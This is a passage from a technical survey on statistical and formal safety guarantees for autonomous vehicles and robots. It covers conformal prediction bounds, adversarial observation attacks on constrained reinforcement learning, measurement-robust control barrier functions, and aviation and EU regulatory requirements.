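For a failure probability of δ, the method needs at least (1 − δ)/δ test runs, which is 19 for δ = 0.05 and 999 for δ = 0.001. A failure probability of one in a billion would take almost a billion runs.

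The stated probability is also an average over all the sets of test runs a developer might have collected. A developer has only one set, which may contain unusually small errors. With 999 runs and δ = 0.001, the real failure rate has a 37% chance of being above 1 in 1,000 and a 14% chance of being above 2 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 2,995 runs and must use the largest error among them as the limit.

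An adversary breaks the assumption that new runs resemble the test runs. Suppose GPS errors stayed below 20 metres on 2,995 ordinary drone flights. Someone who transmits false signals could still shift the position by 60 metres. Zongo and colleagues cite success rates of 5% to 40% for such attacks in field tests. Adding attacked flights to the test data doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can choose an attack that the tests left out.

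A limit that holds against an adversary must therefore come from what the adversary can physically do. For example, encrypted signatures on the GPS signal would make false signals harder to produce.

### From single steps to whole runs

Suppose the error at each step lies in the certified set with probability 0.999, and a run has 1,000 steps. The union bound says that the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each step. Here that sum is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the bound guarantees nothing about the run. This is not just excessive caution, because the same figure of 0.999 per step is compatible with very different runs:

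| When errors leave the set | Share of runs with every error inside the set |
|---|---|
| At one random step in every run | 0 |
| Independently at each step | 0.368 |
| At every step in one run out of 1,000, and never in the others | 0.999 |

If a single error falls outside the set, the certificate no longer covers that run, even if the error does no harm. The guarantee must therefore apply to whole runs.

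One way to get such a guarantee is to allow a lower failure probability at each step. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) explain in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that the failure probability at each of T steps must then be the acceptable probability for the whole run divided by T. To guarantee a probability of 0.999 for a run of 1,000 steps, each step needs 0.999999, which takes 999,999 test runs. The procedure above needs only 999 because it records the largest error in each run, so its guarantee already covers the whole run.

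A single limit on observation error for the whole run can be much too wide in most situations. A camera image may blur only at high speed, and a laser sensor may get false reflections only at certain angles. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions with separate limits, chosen so that all of them hold throughout a run with the required probability. They then use these limits in a reachability analysis. On a small car that has to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car, the regional limits gave smaller reachable sets than limits that vary with time.

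The result is still a probability. If a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and the proof covers each trip with probability 0.999, about ten trips a day may be uncovered.

### Wrong equations of motion

A developer can treat errors in the equations of motion the same way, by measuring them on test runs and making the controller allow for them. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where this method causes the accident it should prevent.

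A vehicle on a line must stay at positions x ≥ 0. In the model, a command u moves it at velocity u, but its real velocity is −(1 + x)u, in the opposite direction. During testing, the controller always gives the same negative command, so the vehicle moves away from the boundary and every run is safe. Conformal prediction gives a valid bound r on the model's error in those runs.

A new controller allows for an error of r. It calculates that at x = 0 a safe command must be at least r. That command actually drives the vehicle across the boundary at a speed of at least r, so a larger safety margin makes the failure worse.

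The limit was correct for the test controller, but the new controller gives different commands, so the model's errors follow a different distribution. Perception errors can shift too, because what a camera sees depends on where the controller drives. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose changing the controller gradually. They calculate how much each change could increase the error, widen the limit by that amount, and collect new runs. Their method requires a bound on how much a change in the controller can alter the runs. Evidence about the model has to come from runs with the controller that people will use, or one provably close to it.

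### Policies at the edge of their safety limit

A high return doesn't establish safety, so constrained reinforcement learning measures harm separately from reward. At each step the agent receives both a reward and a cost, such as a cost of 1 whenever it exceeds a speed limit. It must maximize reward while keeping its expected discounted cost at or below a threshold κ.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that this goal leaves no safety margin. If some policy could earn more by exceeding the cost threshold κ, the best permitted policy has an expected cost of exactly κ. For example, suppose a careful policy earns 100 at a cost of 5, a fast one earns 150 at a cost of 25, and κ is 10. An agent that picks the fast policy with probability 0.25 at the start of each run earns 112.5 on average, at an average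 cost of exactly 10, but a quarter of its runs cost 25 and exceed the threshold.

Any attack that raises the cost of such a policy breaks the limit. An attacker can do this by choosing false observations that raise the agent's reward. The policy already earns the most reward possible within the limit, so an attack that makes it earn more must push its cost above κ, and someone who monitors only the reward would not notice.

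Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit or crossing either of two boundaries. The table gives the average cost per episode without an attack, followed by the highest average under any of three attacks.

| Training | Car | Four-legged Ant |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.16 → 184 | 1.3 → 121 |
| SA penalty on changes in action | 0 → 14 | 0.7 → 123 |
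| Under attacks that raise the cost | 0 → 0.02 | 0 → 5.3 |
| Under attacks that raise the reward | 0 → 0.04 | 0 → 1.6 |

The attack that raised the undefended car's cost to 184 also raised its reward from 561 to 625. On Ant, the SA penalty gave no protection against the worst attack, but the agent still earned a high reward. Earlier robustness tests commonly used an attack that changes actions as much as possible. This attack lowered the robots' rewards but often didn't raise their costs. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot that performs badly may stay away from danger. A test that measures only reward can therefore miss unsafe behaviour.

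When there was no attack, training under attack reduced the reward by 10% to 15% on these two tasks, and by about half for a drone that had to fly in a circle.

These measured costs are not guarantees. Liu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the cost under attack, but it exceeds the original threshold κ unless the policy ignores small changes in its observations. To certify κ, a designer would otherwise have to train the agent to a stricter threshold. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, the limit is informative only if no false observation shifts more than about 0.25 percentage points of probability between actions.

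*TCRL* trains agents to limit their estimated worst-case cost and tests them against errors that build up over time. In a task where a simulated ball had to run between boundaries, this kind of attack raised the average cost to 29.3 for an agent trained with the method of Liu and colleagues, but only to 1.6 for *TCRL*'s agent. Under the ordinary cost-raising attack, however, *TCRL*'s agent had a higher cost than the other agent on all four tasks.

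*TCRL* also restricts errors less than it seems to. Its limit on how much the error can change grows at each step by a fraction of the latest error. If that fraction is a tenth and the adversary uses its full budget ε, the limit reaches 2ε after about 20 steps and no longer has any effect.

### Barrier functions with a margin for measurement error

Control theorists can limit actions directly, without relying on an average cost. They describe the safe states by a function h that is zero or positive when the system is safe and negative when it is not. Suppose h changes over time at the rate F(x) + G(x)u, where x is the true state, u is the action, and G describes the action's effect. A control barrier function allows only actions that satisfy

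F(x) + G(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. At the boundary it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

The controller has only an estimate x̂ of the state. If the estimate can be wrong by up to ε, Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, require a stronger condition:

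F(x̂) + G(x̂)u − ε(L_F + L_α + L_G‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

L_F, L_α and L_G are the fastest rates at which F, α(h) and G change with the state. The subtracted term is the most the two sides could change between x̂ and the true state, so the original condition holds at the true state too.

Suppose a controller sets the speed of a car heading for a wall. Let h be the distance to the wall and α(h) = 0.5h. With perfect readings, the car may drive at up to 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres away. If the reading can be wrong by one metre, the stronger condition limits the speed to 4.5 metres per second, which is safe even if the wall is only 9 metres away.

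This guarantee concerns safety and covers the whole run, but it still depends on the equations of motion and on ε. There may also be no action that satisfies the condition. If the effect of an action is too uncertain, a larger action makes the left-hand side smaller, and the system has to be safe without the controller's help. Engineers often add a term that lets the controller break the condition at a penalty. The controller then always has an action to take, but the proof no longer applies whenever it breaks the condition.

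The theorem also assumes that the same state always produces the same measurement, but an adversary can change its report while the car is stationary. The margin covers any single report within ε, but a controller that acts on separate readings also needs a margin for the time between them. Zongo and colleagues point out that barrier methods often require known dynamics, true observations or central coordination. They trained a policy for their drones instead, because unreliable GPS undermines these assumptions.

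### Conditions of use

A proof may be correct but cover only certain conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) considers a controller that predicts how nearby agents will move. If these agents behave differently from those in the training data, guarantees calibrated on that data may no longer hold.

To support this premise, a developer can write down the permitted conditions, such as dry roads in daylight, and add a monitor that stops the car when they no longer hold. False observations may also cause the monitor to fail. For example, if the GPS position is false, the monitor may register the car as inside its approved area after it has left.

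Sensors also change with age. An operator could use the method in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* to decide how much drift in the error rates to accept before recalibrating the sensors. If the policy's return measures only task performance, though, the accepted drift may still be unsafe.

### What certifying bodies ask for

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning. It covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions under human oversight. A central requirement is "learning assurance", a structured process for developing and checking a trained model. In a report on a related research project, EASA said several areas needed more research to find workable ways of showing compliance.

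EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to each area of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model make mistakes. The article doesn't specify a perturbation norm, a perturbation budget or a method of proof. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

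ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as low sun blinding a working camera. Manufacturers look for the conditions that trigger these hazards and test for ones they have not foreseen. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, including deliberate attacks on a sensor. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI components in vehicles and calls for an argument, backed by evidence, that they are safe enough.

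None of these bodies seems to require a proof over a norm ball or to accept one as sufficient evidence of safety, but a developer could still include one in a larger safety case.

### Is a norm-ball proof useful evidence?

Supporters can argue that such a proof covers attacks nobody has thought to test. It can also help investigators after an accident. If the true and reported positions differed by no more than one metre, some other premise of the proof must have been false.

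Critics can reply that people will read "certified" as "safe". A developer may also choose a perturbation budget for which the proof succeeds, rather than the one that matches the sensor. Training for such a proof may even direct effort away from the real danger. The SA penalty was designed for robustness within a norm ball, yet on Ant it left the robot as unsafe under attack as one with no defence.

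Much of this disagreement depends on where ε comes from. A one-metre error limit for a GPS receiver can come from measurements, and an operator can keep checking it in service. A limit of 1/255 per pixel is much harder to justify this way, because glare, fog or a dirty lens can easily change an image by more.
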